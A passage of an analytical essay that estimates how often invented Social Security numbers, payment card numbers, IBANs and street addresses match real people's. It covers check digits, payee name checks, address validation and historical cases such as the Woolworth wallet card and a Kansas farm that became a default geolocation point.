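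Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that, on the government's reading, a defendant who made up a number would have broken this law, and would get two more years, only if the number happened to be real. Chief Justice John Roberts had raised the same problem at the hearing, when he asked about a defendant who used a "number he picked out of the air". The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court questions use of 'ID theft' law against illegal workers* (2009) also reports that the defence lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that about 400 million of about 1 billion possible numbers had been used. The government's lawyer, Toby Heytens, said Flores-Figueroa knew that the number could belong to a real person.

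Someone can know that a number is likely to be real without knowing that it is. The ruling did not make it legal to use an invented number, and Flores-Figueroa remained guilty of the immigration offences.

### Six in ten possible numbers have been issued

Russell's 40% was too low because it was based on all one billion nine-digit numbers, including many that the SSA never issues. Its rules exclude 102 of the 1,000 possible combinations for the first three digits, one of the 100 for the next two and one of the 10,000 for the last four. That leaves 898 × 99 × 9,999 = 888,931,098 numbers with a valid format. *The Story of the Social Security Number* puts the total issued by December 2008 at over 450 million, so more than 50% of those numbers had already been issued when the justices heard the case.

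The SSA had issued about 531 million different numbers by March 2023, or 59.7% of those with a valid format, according to *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), a report by its auditor, the Office of the Inspector General (OIG). Many of the holders are dead. The SSA's death file covered about 137 million people, and another 18.9 million born in 1920 or earlier had no recorded death. Nearly all of those 18.9 million must have died too, since only about 86,000 US residents were 100 or older.

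| Format-valid numbers in early 2023 | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never issued | 358 million | 40.3% |
| Holder recorded as dead | 137 million | 15.4% |
| Holder born in 1920 or earlier, no death recorded | 18.9 million | 2.1% |
| All other issued numbers | 375 million | 42.2% |

The last row is probably a little too high as a count of living holders, because the US population was about 335 million. Some of the difference will be people who have left the country, but some will be unrecorded deaths and people with two numbers. A density of about 40% therefore seems reasonable, counting only living holders.

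SSA's *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2025* shows that the agency issued 6.9 million numbers in 2023 and 7.5 million in 2024. Adding these to the March 2023 count, after subtracting those already counted in early 2023, gives about 544 million by the end of 2024, or 61% of the numbers the SSA can issue. That share can only rise because the SSA, unlike phone companies, does not reuse numbers. At the 2024 rate, the remaining 345 million would last about 46 years.

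### Why older ranges are fuller

These averages combine ranges that differ greatly. SSA's *Structure of the Social Security Number (SSN)* (2011) explains that the first three digits, called the area number, used to reflect the state in the applicant's mailing address. Each state had a fixed set of area numbers, so a state with many applicants used up its numbers faster than one with few. Within each area, the agency worked through the next two digits, the group number, in a set order, and it published the highest group it had reached. Almost every number in the groups it had finished was issued, while the groups it had not reached were empty.

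On 25 June 2011 the SSA began assigning numbers at random. SSA's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* says the change was meant to make a person's number harder to work out from public information and to make the supply last longer in every state. The change ended the link between area numbers and states and opened area numbers the agency had never used. It also made the published list useless for checking new numbers. Before the change, a lender could reject a number from a group the agency had not yet reached, but now almost any number in a valid format could have been issued.

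The SSA said that about 420 million numbers were available for assignment under the new system, which implies that it had already issued about 469 million. It has since issued roughly 75 million more. If these are spread evenly over the 420 million, about 18% of the numbers that were free in 2011 now have an owner, while nearly every number in the ranges filled before then has been issued. The gap is smaller when only living holders are counted, because almost all the dead held older numbers. About two-thirds of the older numbers have living holders, which is still nearly four times the share of the newer ones.

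Most people whose Social Security numbers appear in court filings, old forms and leaked documents probably got them before 2011. In those years the agency was filling the ranges that are now fuller. Prefix completion therefore probably makes an invented number more likely to match a living person's, as it does with phone numbers, although nobody seems to have measured this for Social Security numbers.

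### The number in the wallet

The best-documented case of many people using one number began in 1938, when the E. H. Ferree company of Lockport, New York, put a sample Social Security card in each of its wallets to show that a card would fit. According to SSA's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth*, a company executive decided to use 078-05-1120, the real number of his secretary, Hilda Schrader Whitcher.

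Woolworth and other department stores sold the wallets all over the country. The card was half the size of a real one, printed in red and marked "specimen", but many buyers took the number as their own. Use peaked in 1943, when 5,755 people were using it. The SSA cancelled the number, gave Whitcher a new one and publicized the mistake, but 12 people were still using the old number in 1977. In all, over 40,000 people reported it as theirs. Whitcher found the misuse mostly a nuisance, though the FBI came to her door to ask about it.

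The SSA knows of more than a dozen similar cases, usually involving a made-up number on a picture of a card. The agency caused one itself with a 1940 pamphlet that showed the invented number 219-09-9999. In 1962 a woman went to the Social Security office in Provo, Utah, to complain that her new employer would not accept this number, and showed the pamphlet as proof that the number was hers.

These cases resulted from copying rather than chance, and they show that a label helps little once a sample leaves its original setting. A chatbot's sample tax form could spread a number in the same way, particularly if the model gives many users the same number.

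### How many numbers have more than one name

In 2010 the consumer-risk company ID Analytics searched commercial records, such as credit applications, for shared Social Security numbers. Its *20 Million Americans Have Multiple Social Security Numbers Associated With Their Name* reports that more than 40 million of the more than 280 million numbers examined were linked to several people. The company sells services that detect identity fraud, so it had a reason to publicize a large figure, but its chief technology officer said that most cases were probably typing errors in credit applications, which then spread through the system (CBS News' *For 20 Million Americans, One Social Security Number's Not Enough*).

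Because so many Social Security numbers have been assigned, getting one digit wrong is more likely to produce another person's number. The numbers have no check digit, so one with a single wrong digit usually still has a valid format. If the error is in the last four digits, the number stays in the same group, where before 2011 nearly every number had an owner.

A later study by the company tried to count only deliberate changes. It found eight million people using two or more Social Security numbers, National Mortgage News' *ID Analytics* reports. That is well below the 20 million whose names had several numbers attached, which fits the view that most of those cases were errors. Neither study shows how many of the deliberate users invented a number rather than borrowing, buying or stealing one.

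The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, searched wage records in a national employment database for signs of Social Security number misuse. Its *Employment-Related Identity Fraud* (2020) covers 122.8 million people with wages between August and October 2016. About 2.9 million of their numbers had at least one warning sign, most often wages from three or more employers in the same quarter. One number had wages from 15 employers in 14 states.

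People can have three jobs in a quarter for innocent reasons, so the 2.9 million figure is not a count of victims. The study also used only wage records in which the name and number had already matched the SSA's files, so a worker who made up a number and gave a different name from its holder's would normally not appear in the data.

Numbers invented by workers are more likely to be among the wage reports that fail to match. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and self-employed people reported $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older. The SSA set these reports aside, mainly because the personal details did not match. SSA OIG found one number on 405 of the reports and another 210 numbers on at least 50 each. Independent guesses would almost never repeat this often. In a later five-year period, about 52 million wage reports of all kinds failed to match.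 If each had carried a number drawn at random, with equal odds, from the 889 million, the average number would have appeared on 0.06 reports. The repeats are much more likely to come from people copying or reselling the same forged cards.

### How someone else's wages or debts reach the holder

A US employer sends each worker's annual wage statement, Form W-2, to the SSA, which compares the name and number with its master file. If they match, the agency adds the wages to the holder's earnings record; otherwise it keeps the report in a suspense file until it can find the right person. A report that pairs an invented number with an unrelated name should therefore go into the suspense file and not affect the real holder's benefits.

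The tax system is less protected. The SSA sends wage data to the IRS, which looks for people who seem to have left income off their returns. GAO warns that the IRS may pursue the number's holder for tax on wages that someone else earned. If the wages do get into the holder's earnings record, they can also distort retirement planning and may reduce the payments of holders on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money.

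Some workers who can't get a Social Security number use somebody else's at work, then file a tax return under a separate taxpayer number and attach the W-2, which lets the IRS detect the mismatch directly. In 2018 the agency marked 818,097 accounts because the Social Security number on such a W-2 belonged to another person. Some of these numbers were probably invented, but the count doesn't distinguish them from borrowed or stolen ones, and it leaves out workers who did not file a return. The IRS now examines every W-2 attached to these returns, rather than only the first two. As of January 2026, its checks for this kind of fraud still did not use other signs, such as many wage records under one number, according to online updates to GAO (2020).

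Lenders can create false records under a real person's Social Security number. In synthetic identity fraud, a criminal builds a new identity, often by combining a real number with other details. According to GAO's *Watching Out for Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2017), criminals often choose the numbers of people who are not using credit, particularly children, the elderly and the homeless. If these people later apply for credit, they may find inaccurate records attached to their numbers.

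Children are exposed mainly because the misuse of their numbers can go unnoticed for years. Adults may notice a tax letter or a rejected loan, but if someone starts using a two-year-old's number, the child may not apply for a job or a credit card for another 15 years. GAO found wages under the numbers of 33,856 children younger than 14, although some of these children will have earned the money themselves through work such as acting. *What Is Employment Identity Theft?*, from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US organization that advises victims, reports that fraudulent employment made up about 5% of the identity misuse cases people brought to it, and a substantially higher share for minors.

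Random assignment has also changed who is likely to be affected when an invented number in the newer ranges matches a real one. Children under 15 received 73% of the numbers issued in 2015, 84% in 2020 and 56% in 2024, and most of the rest went to adults under 50. An invented number that was still unassigned in 2011 is less likely to belong to anyone, but if it does, the holder is probably a child, a young person or someone who came to the country recently.

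### Checking the number alone, or with a name and birth date

Suppose a generator makes a million identities, each with an evenly drawn number, a birth date from the past 80 years and a name that one person in 10,000 has. If these details are independent of one another, the number of accidental matches falls sharply with each detail that a check includes:

| What has to match an SSA record | Expected matches per million |
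|---|---|
| Number only | 610,000 |
| Number and name | 61 |
| Number and birth date | About 21 |
| Number, name and birth date | 0.002 |

A system that checks only the number will attach most of these invented identities to a real person's record, while one that requires all three details to match will almost never do so by accident. Some banks check names before a payment for the same reason. But the number may still belong to a real person, who is protected only in systems that run the full check.

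Strict checks can reject genuine records, because these contain spelling mistakes, married names and incomplete compound surnames. SSA OIG's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026) examined 13.9 billion comparisons between outside data and the SSA's master file in 2021–2025. The systems confirmed 91% of them and left 1.3 billion unmatched. In one case, a slight difference in the spelling of a first name kept a death report out of the file, and the agency overpaid about $46,908.

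The auditors found that better rules could have matched all 30 of the unmatched reports they examined. They had picked the 30 by judgment rather than at random, however, so the result is weak evidence about the other 1.3 billion. When SSA staff ran 300 suspended wage reports through a more flexible program, only seven matched with at least 90% confidence. Looser rules would also produce more wrong matches. For instance, if the SSA compared only surnames, and 1% of people had the invented surname, the 61 accidental matches in the table would become 6,100.

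Even a match on all three details can't rule out a mistake by the agency. *Same Birthday, Same Social Security Number, Same Mess For Two Florida Women*, a post by itwbennett on the technology site Slashdot, describes two women with the same name and birthday to whom the SSA had given the same number. The agency took 25 years to admit the error, and the women had trouble getting loans and had tax returns rejected. In an older audit, SSA OIG found records on which staff had put two people under one number while handling card requests. In one case, the agency used the same earnings to calculate two people's benefits, which led to an overpayment of $49,100.

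A software developer can't use the SSA's checking services to find out which invented numbers belong to real people. Employers can use them to verify their workers, and private companies can pay for a version that requires the holder's consent, which a developer can't get without knowing who the holder is. A failed match would show only that the name and number don't belong together, so the number could still be someone else's. Some other countries avoid the problem by publishing test identities that belong to nobody.

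## Payment card and bank account numbers

Payment card numbers and international bank account numbers contain check digits, which US Social Security numbers lack. Most random strings fail the check, so a language model that makes up a card number without calculating the check digit usually writes one that nobody can hold. Ordinary software can easily calculate check digits, though, and many tools that generate test data do so deliberately.

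### How the Luhn check works

The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others using a rule that the IBM scientist Hans Peter Luhn patented in 1960. A checker doubles every second digit, moving left from the second-to-last, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the digits it didn't double, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

Payment companies publish 5555 5555 5555 4444 for testing software. Doubling every second digit turns the final 4444 into 8, 4, 8, 4, which adds up to 24. Six of the twelve fives stay as they are and contribute 30. The other six double to 10, whose digits add up to 1, so they contribute 6. The total is 60, a multiple of 10, so the number passes the Luhn check.

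For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit makes the Luhn total a multiple of 10, so one random 16-digit number in ten passes the check, as does every real card number. A generator that enforces the check therefore discards only numbers that no real card could have, and each number it keeps is ten times as likely as a random one to be in use.

The check also makes a nearly correct card number safer than a nearly correct phone number. Changing a single digit of a valid card number always makes it fail the check, so a model that recalls a real card number with one digit wrong has written a number that belongs to nobody. If two digits are wrong, one in nine of the resulting numbers passes, because exactly one of the nine possible wrong values for the second digit cancels out the first error.

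### How the prefix changes the odds

The leading digits of a card number identify the company that issued it. This prefix used to have six digits, and the industry has been moving to eight. Issuers don't generally publish how many live cards they have under each prefix, so any estimate of the share of possible numbers in use has to rely on an assumed count.

Suppose an issuer has one million live cards with 16-digit numbers under one prefix. If the prefix has six digits, nine digits are free and the last is a check digit, so there are a billion valid numbers and 0.1% of them belong to live cards. An eight-digit prefix leaves only seven free digits, so there are ten million valid numbers and 10% of them belong to live cards.

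Both figures can describe the same cards. If all one million share their first eight digits, a model that copies six of those digits and picks the rest evenly at random will produce a live card number once in every 1,000 valid attempts. A model that copies all eight will produce one once in every ten. Prefix completion had the same effect on phone numbers. Even 10% is well below the 60% to 80% density of US mobile blocks.

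### The remainder of 97

An international bank account number, or IBAN, starts with a two-letter country code and two check digits, followed by the bank and account details in a national format. To check an IBAN, software moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. It then divides the resulting number by 97, and the remainder must be 1.

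A widely published example is GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, which has an invented bank code. After the rearrangement it becomes 3214282912345698765432161182, which leaves a remainder of 1, so it passes the check.

The IBAN check uses the remainder after dividing by 97, so about one random attempt in 97 passes. Enforcing the check makes each generated number about 97 times as likely to belong to a real account, compared with ten times for a card number. As with cards, a number with a single wrong digit always fails the check.

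A model can get some of the check digits right by imitation. French account details contain an older two-digit key that also depends on division by 97, so nearly all French IBANs begin with FR76. A model that chose both pairs of digits at random would get both right about once in 9,400 attempts. If it had learned to start with FR76, it would need only the right key and would succeed about once in 97 attempts.

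German IBANs have ten-digit account numbers under each bank code, and British IBANs have eight-digit account numbers under each branch code. The next table assumes that one million numbers are in use under each prefix and that the remaining digits are drawn uniformly at random.

| Prefix the model gets right | Valid numbers left | Density with the check enforced | Chance of a live number with check digits at random |
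|---|---|---|---|
| Six digits of a card number | 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Eight digits of a card number | 10 million | 10% | 1% |
| Bank code, ten-digit account number | 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Bank and branch code, eight-digit account number | 100 million | 1% | 0.01% |

The figures in the bank account rows may be too low. If a bank numbers its accounts in sequence or pads short account numbers with leading zeros, its live numbers are bunched together, and a model that imitates published examples would tend to produce numbers in the same range. Some banks also build a further check into the account number, which leaves fewer valid numbers for the same number of customers.

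### What models and test-data tools produce

I know of no published measurement of how often language models' invented card numbers or IBANs pass these checks. The nearest work is *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025), which tested whether models could tell if any string would meet a given written requirement. Its 340 requirements covered strings such as email addresses, dates, book numbers and IBANs. One string that GPT-4o returned, 1-234-56789-X, has the right check character for a ten-character book number, but its digits count upwards, so the model probably copied a familiar example.

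Without a measurement, the share of invented numbers that pass the check-digit test could plausibly be low or high. A model that picks check digits without calculating them should pass about 10% of the time for cards and 1% for IBANs, while one that writes a short program to compute them should pass every time. For IBANs, that difference changes the chance of matching a real account by a factor of 97. A high pass rate wouldn't necessarily mean a high risk, because a model that keeps reproducing published test numbers would pass every time without producing a number that belongs to anyone.

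Ordinary generators are easier to assess because their documentation often states whether they enforce the check. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of software that removes personal details from text, builds card numbers from an issuer's prefix, random digits and a correct Luhn digit. It aims for identifiers that are as realistic as possible while avoiding real individuals, but these aims conflict because a correct Luhn digit makes a match with a real card ten times as likely. The Malaysian version, *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), also picks a bank that operates in Malaysia and invents an account number of the length that bank uses. It reports using no real card numbers. That can be true of the inputs, but nobody can confirm it for the outputs without the issuers' records.

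Researchers have a reason to use fake numbers that pass the validity checks. *AgentLeak* (2026), which tests whether groups of AI agents leak private data, includes them to test detectors that look for a valid format. A detector that ignores invalid card numbers would miss every invalid fake, so a test using invalid fakes would understate how well the detector finds real numbers. A fake that matches a real number harms nobody as long as it stays inside the test.

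In everyday software, it is harder to guarantee that fake numbers won't leave the system. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a privacy tool that replaces the personal details in people's messages to language models with realistic substitutes. The substitute card numbers pass the Luhn check, and the substitute US bank routing numbers, which identify a bank, pass their own check, so later software will accept both. The tool also guarantees that no substitute repeats within a session, but a substitute could still be a stranger's card number.

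Invented card numbers are safer if they aren't made to pass the Luhn check. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of OpenAI's GPT models, used 16 random digits as a card number. Nine in ten such numbers fail the check, and many of the rest start with digits that no issuer uses.

Deliberately using invalid check digits is safer still. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) uses 60 fictional people whose Swiss IBANs have the check digits 00. The standard calculation produces only check digits from 02 to 98, so no bank would issue these IBANs. The fictional people's Swiss social insurance numbers also have wrong check digits. They have no phone numbers, because a random Swiss number could belong to a real subscriber and phone numbers have no check digit that could be made invalid.

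This method has two small gaps. About one in 97 IBANs with the check digits 00 still leaves a remainder of 1, so a checker that tests only the remainder will accept it. And if someone replaces the 00 with the correct check digits, the result is a valid IBAN that could be in use. Drawing the account number from a range that the bank never uses would close both gaps, but outsiders rarely know of such a range.

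### Taking money and sending it

A live card number is usually not enough to take the holder's money, because online shops normally ask for the expiry date and a security code as well. If a generator invented all three, with 60 possible expiry months and 1,000 possible codes, only about one live card number in 60,000 would have the correct expiry date and code.

In Europe, the cardholder usually has to approve an online payment too, often in a banking app. The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of OSMP, the French body that monitors payment security, describes a further limit on online payments that bypass the standard approval system. Since January 2026, French issuers should reject these payments once one card's spending with one merchant passes €0.01 in 24 hours, if the merchant's payment provider is in the European Economic Area. For orders by phone or post, the limit is €500. Some industries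 are exempt from this €500 limit, but OSMP wants to end those exemptions by the close of 2026.

Fraud made up 0.322% of the value of phone and postal orders in 2025, compared with 0.011% for payments in person. Presumably nearly all of the phone and postal fraud involved stolen details, since someone who invented a card number would rarely also guess the right expiry date.

InternetUA's *Помилковий переказ на чужу картку* (2026) explains that people in Ukraine often transfer money from one card to another with only the recipient's 16-digit card number. If the sender enters a wrong number that belongs to another active card, the money can go to a stranger. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank for help, but it may be unable to recover the money, and the recipient's bank may refuse to identify the recipient. Some payment terminals show the recipient's first name and the first letter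 of the surname, which gives the sender a chance to notice the mistake.

Bank transfers carry the same risk because account numbers are used to receive money. A chatbot might invent an IBAN when a user asks how to donate to a charity, or put one on a sample invoice that a small business then sends out unchanged. Banking software rejects the number if its check digits are wrong. If they are right but no such account exists, the payment should fail or be returned. If the account does exist, the money goes to a stranger, who has to deal with an unexplained deposit, and the person who paid bears the loss.

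People already make mistakes like this without AI. FF News' *Nearly One in Ten Have Accidentally Made a Payment* reports a survey by the payments company Moneyhub in which 9% of people had transferred money to the wrong recipient and 8% had received money from someone unexpected or unknown. Moneyhub benefits from a large figure because it sells an alternative to typing in account details. The 9% figure also doesn't distinguish people who typed a wrong number from those who picked the wrong contact.

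An IBAN can also be used to take money from an account by direct debit. A company that loaded invented account details into a live billing system could try to collect money from strangers. Consumers in the euro payment area can claim a refund of a direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason, so they are likely to get the money back if they notice in time.

### Checking the name before paying

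Until recently, many banks sent transfers to the account number given without checking the name. Britain's Confirmation of Payee service, which began in 2020, compares the name and number before a payment to a new recipient. By June 2025, more than 320 organizations used it. The rate of claims by British banks to recover payments sent in error has fallen by 53%. This is the most direct evidence that name checks prevent misdirected payments, although other changes, such as better banking apps, may explain part of the fall.

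Credit Connect's *Bank of Ireland fined £3.7m after missing Confirmation of Payee safeguard deadline* reports that the bank introduced the check 14 months late, and that customers added 1.14 million new payees and sent £6.9 billion without it. That is about £6,000 per new payee. Most of this money will have reached the right people, so the £6.9 billion is the amount that was at risk, not the amount lost.

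In the euro area, banks have had to offer a similar check free of charge since 9 October 2025. The payer's bank sends the name and IBAN to the payee's bank, which gives one of four replies: match, close match, no match or verification not possible (Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025)). The payer can go ahead after any of these replies, and the money then goes to the account with that IBAN, whoever holds it.

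Early results come from two publications titled *Verification of Payee*, one by Luxembourg's banking association, ABBL (2025), and the other by Cazenave and Hollette of the French bank Natixis.

| Reply | Luxembourg, autumn 2025 | France, December 2025 and January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 60% | 66% |
| Close match | 19% | 13% |
| No match | 14% | 19% |
| Not possible or no answer | 7% | 2% |

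Most "no match" replies can't be due to wrong account numbers. Suppose one transfer in 1,000 has the wrong account number, and all of these get a "no match" reply. At the French rate of 19%, only one warning in 190 would then concern a wrong account. The others would mostly come from typing errors, trading names and incomplete company names. Kirchmann warns in *Verification of Payee* that frequent mismatches can teach customers to ignore the warnings.

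Surveys probably overstate the benefit for the same reason. According to Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the check by February 2026, and half of those said that it or an equivalent service had helped prevent incorrect transfers. That would be about a third of the population within five months. In Moneyhub's survey, only 9% had ever sent money to the wrong recipient. The countries and questions differ, but many Latvians probably counted correcting a mistyped name as preventing an incorrect transfer.

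Name checks work better against invented account numbers than against fraud. When a chatbot invents an IBAN for a real charity, the stranger who holds the account almost never has the charity's name. But a fraudster can choose a name that matches the account. In a note published with Cazenave and Hollette's article, the anti-fraud coordinator Chrystel-Anne Pomel describes criminals who suggest naming a company's finance chief, instead of the company, as the recipient of a transfer.

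To illustrate the effect of each barrier, suppose people try to pay a million invented IBANs, 1% of valid IBANs are live, the name check flags every live one, and one payer in five ignores the warning.

| Stage | Check digits at random | Check digits computed |
|---|---|---|
| IBANs that people try to pay | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| IBANs that pass the check | About 10,300 | 1,000,000 |
| Live accounts among them | About 103 | 10,000 |
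| Payments that reach a stranger | About 21 | 2,000 |

With these figures, the name check cuts misdirected payments by a factor of five, while choosing the check digits at random cuts them by a factor of 97. The factor of five depends entirely on how many payers heed the warning, and I have found no data on that for invented numbers.

### When the name nearly matches

After a close match, the payer sees the name on the account and can correct a misspelling. Finastra's *Streamlining Financial Transactions* (2025) describes the same design in Britain, where the payer might learn that the account belongs to "Joe Bloggs". If the account number was invented, this would disclose a stranger's name. Someone trying to pay J. Smith may also accept an account in the name of John Smith without realizing that it belongs to a different person.

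The payee's bank decides whether a name is a close match or no match, and banks set different thresholds. Kirchmann notes that there is no uniform rule for typing errors or variations in company names. Some payment channels cut long names short, which can turn a correct name into a mismatch. A looser rule produces fewer false alarms, but it also reveals more names and classes more wrong accounts as close matches. An ordinary person's name should rarely be a close match for the name of whoever holds an invented account number. If one holder in 1,000 had a similar enough name, the 10,000 live accounts in the last column of the table would produce about ten close matches.

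### Where nobody checks the name

The name-check scheme covers nearly all payment providers in the euro area. In April 2026, it had 2,743 members there, compared with 2,959 in the scheme for ordinary euro transfers, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). In the other countries that use euro transfers, the name-check scheme had 25 members and the transfer scheme had 580. A customer in Germany who enters an invented IBAN from one of those countries may therefore get no useful reply. The council plans to launch a new version of the name-check scheme in November 2027, which could extend it to more of those countries.

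Businesses often send their bank many transfers in a single file, and Cazenave and Hollette report that most of their corporate clients had not yet adopted the check for these files. Test records with invented supplier accounts could do real damage in such a file, because nobody looks at each payment as it goes out.

The Federal Reserve introduced a name verification tool for financial institutions in January 2026 (PYMNTS, *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape*, 2026). US account numbers have no standard check digit like the IBAN's, so American payers depend more on a name check to catch invented numbers.

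## Street addresses and default locations

Street addresses have no check digits or fixed length. They usually consist of a house number, a street, a town and a postcode. Whether an invented address matches a real one depends mostly on whether these parts belong together.

If software picks a street name and a town separately, the town usually has no such street, unless the name is very common, as High Street is in England. Starting from a real street and inventing only the house number is another form of prefix completion, with the street in place of the area code. The resulting address often exists, because streets tend to have buildings at most of the numbers in their range.

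### A street with 120 occupied buildings

Suppose a street has 120 occupied buildings, each with its own number between 1 and 200. A generator that picks a number uniformly at random from 1 to 200 matches an occupied building 60% of the time (120/200). If it picks from 1 to 9,999 instead, it matches one 1.2% of the time (120/9,999).

Now suppose that a street name and a town picked separately make a real pair 1% of the time, and that the real pairs are streets like this one:

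| How the street is chosen | House number from 1 to 200 | House number from 1 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|
| Real street in its own town | 60% | 1.2% |
| Street name and town picked separately | 0.6% | 0.012% |

The wider range gives less protection on long American streets, where the numbering often jumps to the next hundred at each block and four-digit numbers are common. Language models probably behave more like the first generator, because their training data includes many real streets and they tend to write small house numbers.

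Addresses stay in use longer than phone numbers. A house listed on a web page ten years ago is probably still standing and occupied. If a model reproduces its address, someone will nearly always be living there, even if the person named on the page has moved away.

### What studies have measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report what share of model-written addresses exist. The closest is *Stochastic Streets*, by Fu, Campo-Nazareno and colleagues (2025). They asked six models for random addresses in Amsterdam, Madrid, Paris and Rome, with 1,000 requests per model for each city, or 24,000 in total. They told the models to make sure the address existed and to give every street the same chance. The models had no access to search or other tools.

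In 1,000 generated Madrid addresses, the most frequent street typically appeared over 200 times, and in one case over 600. If the addresses were drawn evenly from the city's roughly 10,000 streets, about 47 streets would appear more than once, nearly all of them just twice. Part of the reason for the repetition is that the first few letters of an address limit which street names can follow. GPT-4.1 began its Madrid addresses with "C", as in "Calle" (street), with a probability of 99.87%. "Gran" had a probability of less than 0.0005%, so Gran Vía, the city's best-known street, had almost no chance of appearing.

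Fu and colleagues checked only some of the addresses against a register. Four of the five Madrid streets that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, named most often were missing from the city's official list, though some of those names belong to a square or a ring road there. OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, also could not plot many of this model's addresses. The ones it could plot were concentrated at Calle de Alcalá 123 and Paseo de la Castellana 123. As with Fernando's phone number, one or two buildings can get a lot of unwanted attention even when few of the invented addresses match real ones. The other five models may well have done better, so the result for Qwen3-8B does not establish a general rate.

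Addresses in ordinary software test data range from ones that probably don't exist to ones that certainly do. *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (2025) describes a set of artificial patient records that first used addresses from Faker, a popular fake-data library. Some privacy tools could tell these addresses from real ones and ignored them, so the makers replaced them with real addresses from public datasets. *Real, Random Address Data (RRAD)* is a package of 3,220 US addresses. Its makers deliberately left out any link to people or businesses, but they chose only real addresses that Google's mapping service can locate.

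In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Malaysian addresses to fit an assigned state and postcode, using real addresses as examples of the style. Assigning the postcode probably makes an invented address more likely to match a real one, because a model that has learned the area's road names can use one of them.

### How postal data could supply the rate

Mailing software in the United States first checks whether a house number falls within a known range for its street. The ranges in the U.S. Census Bureau's *TIGER/Line Shapefile, 2016, Series Information for the Address Range-Feature County-based Shapefile* (2016) cover every possible number on a stretch of street, even where no building stands. Precisely's *Delivery Point Validation (DPV) Support* gives the example of 42 Main Street, which passes because it falls in the range 00–99, although the building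 no longer exists and the mail goes back to the sender.

The US Postal Service's Delivery Point Validation (DPV) checks whether mail carriers deliver to an exact street number. Google's *Handle United States addresses* lists four result codes. Y means that the full address is confirmed, S that the building is confirmed but the flat number is not, D that the building is confirmed but the flat number is missing, and N that nothing is confirmed. A study of collisions should count Y, S and D as matches, because all three confirm a real building.

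The study would also have to count the addresses that never reach this check. According to USPS's *DPV LPR v26 CASS CYCLE N* (2021), DPV does not respond to an address without a nine-digit ZIP code, which software assigns at an earlier step. Suppose a model writes 1,000 different addresses, 400 of them get a nine-digit code, and DPV confirms 240. The match rate is then 24%, but it would appear to be 60% if the study counted only the 400 addresses with a code.

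Researchers would need permission to test invented addresses this way, because the license covers only "legitimately obtained addresses", according to USPS's *DPV Modifications* (2024). The service is designed to stop people from compiling address lists by guessing. Google warns that it stops validating addresses once it detects an artificially created one. A developer who wants to find out which invented addresses are safe therefore faces much the same obstacle as with Social Security numbers.

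Open databases are an alternative. *MESSY STREETS* (2026), a test of software that turns addresses into map positions, checked that its addresses existed by looking them up in OpenAddresses, a public collection, and in OpenStreetMap. In its best-checked set, 61% of addresses matched OpenAddresses and 39% matched OpenStreetMap, which suggests that a single database would miss many real addresses.

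Researchers can correct for such gaps if they first try the database on addresses they know to be real and on others they know to be false. Let *s* be the share of real addresses that it matches, *f* the share of false ones that it matches by mistake, and *m* the match rate for the model's addresses. The share of the model's addresses that exist is then

(*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

If *m* is 50%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 2%, about 55% of the addresses exist. Even the postal check produces a small percentage of false matches, according to a 2004 letter listed in USPS's *Contact Lists*.

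Commercial geocoders, which turn addresses into map positions, are a poor substitute because they can return the wrong place instead of no place. *Wrong yet Confident* (Padilla, 2026) tested geocoders on 24,501 locations in Puerto Rico where a food aid program had made deliveries. Each geocoder turned a location into an address and then turned that address back into a location. For 10.0% of the 13,221 locations to which Google gave a street address, the second location was more than 2 km from the first. The rate was 0.5% for HERE, another commercial service, and 0.04% for Nominatim, which uses OpenStreetMap.

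In the 30 worst cases, the error ranged from over 10 km to 107 km, yet every result had its geocoder's strongest precision label. Puerto Rico's addresses follow conventions that mainland software handles badly, so these rates are probably higher than in most places. They still show that a geocoder could send a driver with a nonexistent address to a real house. Geocoders also miss real places. None of the three gave a street address for 2,441 of the locations, and property registry records confirmed that at least two of these were officially registered.

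### The farm at 38° north, 97° west

The best-known case of a wrong location harming a household involved a default location rather than a randomly invented one. MaxMind, a company in Massachusetts, sells estimates of the physical locations of IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers or networks online. When MaxMind could tell only that an IP address was in the United States, its database gave a default point near the middle of the country.

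The journalist Kashmir Hill uncovered this case in a 2016 investigation, excerpted in The Week as *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell*. The geographic center of the country is at about 39.83° north, 98.59° west. In 2002 MaxMind chose the simpler coordinates 38° north, 97° west, about 150 miles to the south-east. That point was in the front yard of Joyce Taylor's farmhouse near Potwin, Kansas, on land her family had owned for more than 100 years. By 2016 more than 600 million IP addresses were mapped there, and about 5,000 companies used MaxMind's data.

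Taylor first realized something was wrong in 2011, when a man in Connecticut called, furious that emails were overwhelming his business. FBI agents, federal marshals and tax collectors came to the farm. Ambulance crews came looking for suicidal veterans, and police came looking for runaway children. Strangers accused the residents of fraud and identity theft, published their names and address online, and searched the barn. Someone left a broken toilet in the driveway. The county sheriff eventually put up a sign telling visitors to stay away and call him instead.

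MaxMind said it had always advertised its data as accurate only to a city or ZIP code, and that it had not expected anyone to use the data to find a household. Many people did so anyway, because the database gave them coordinates that looked exact.

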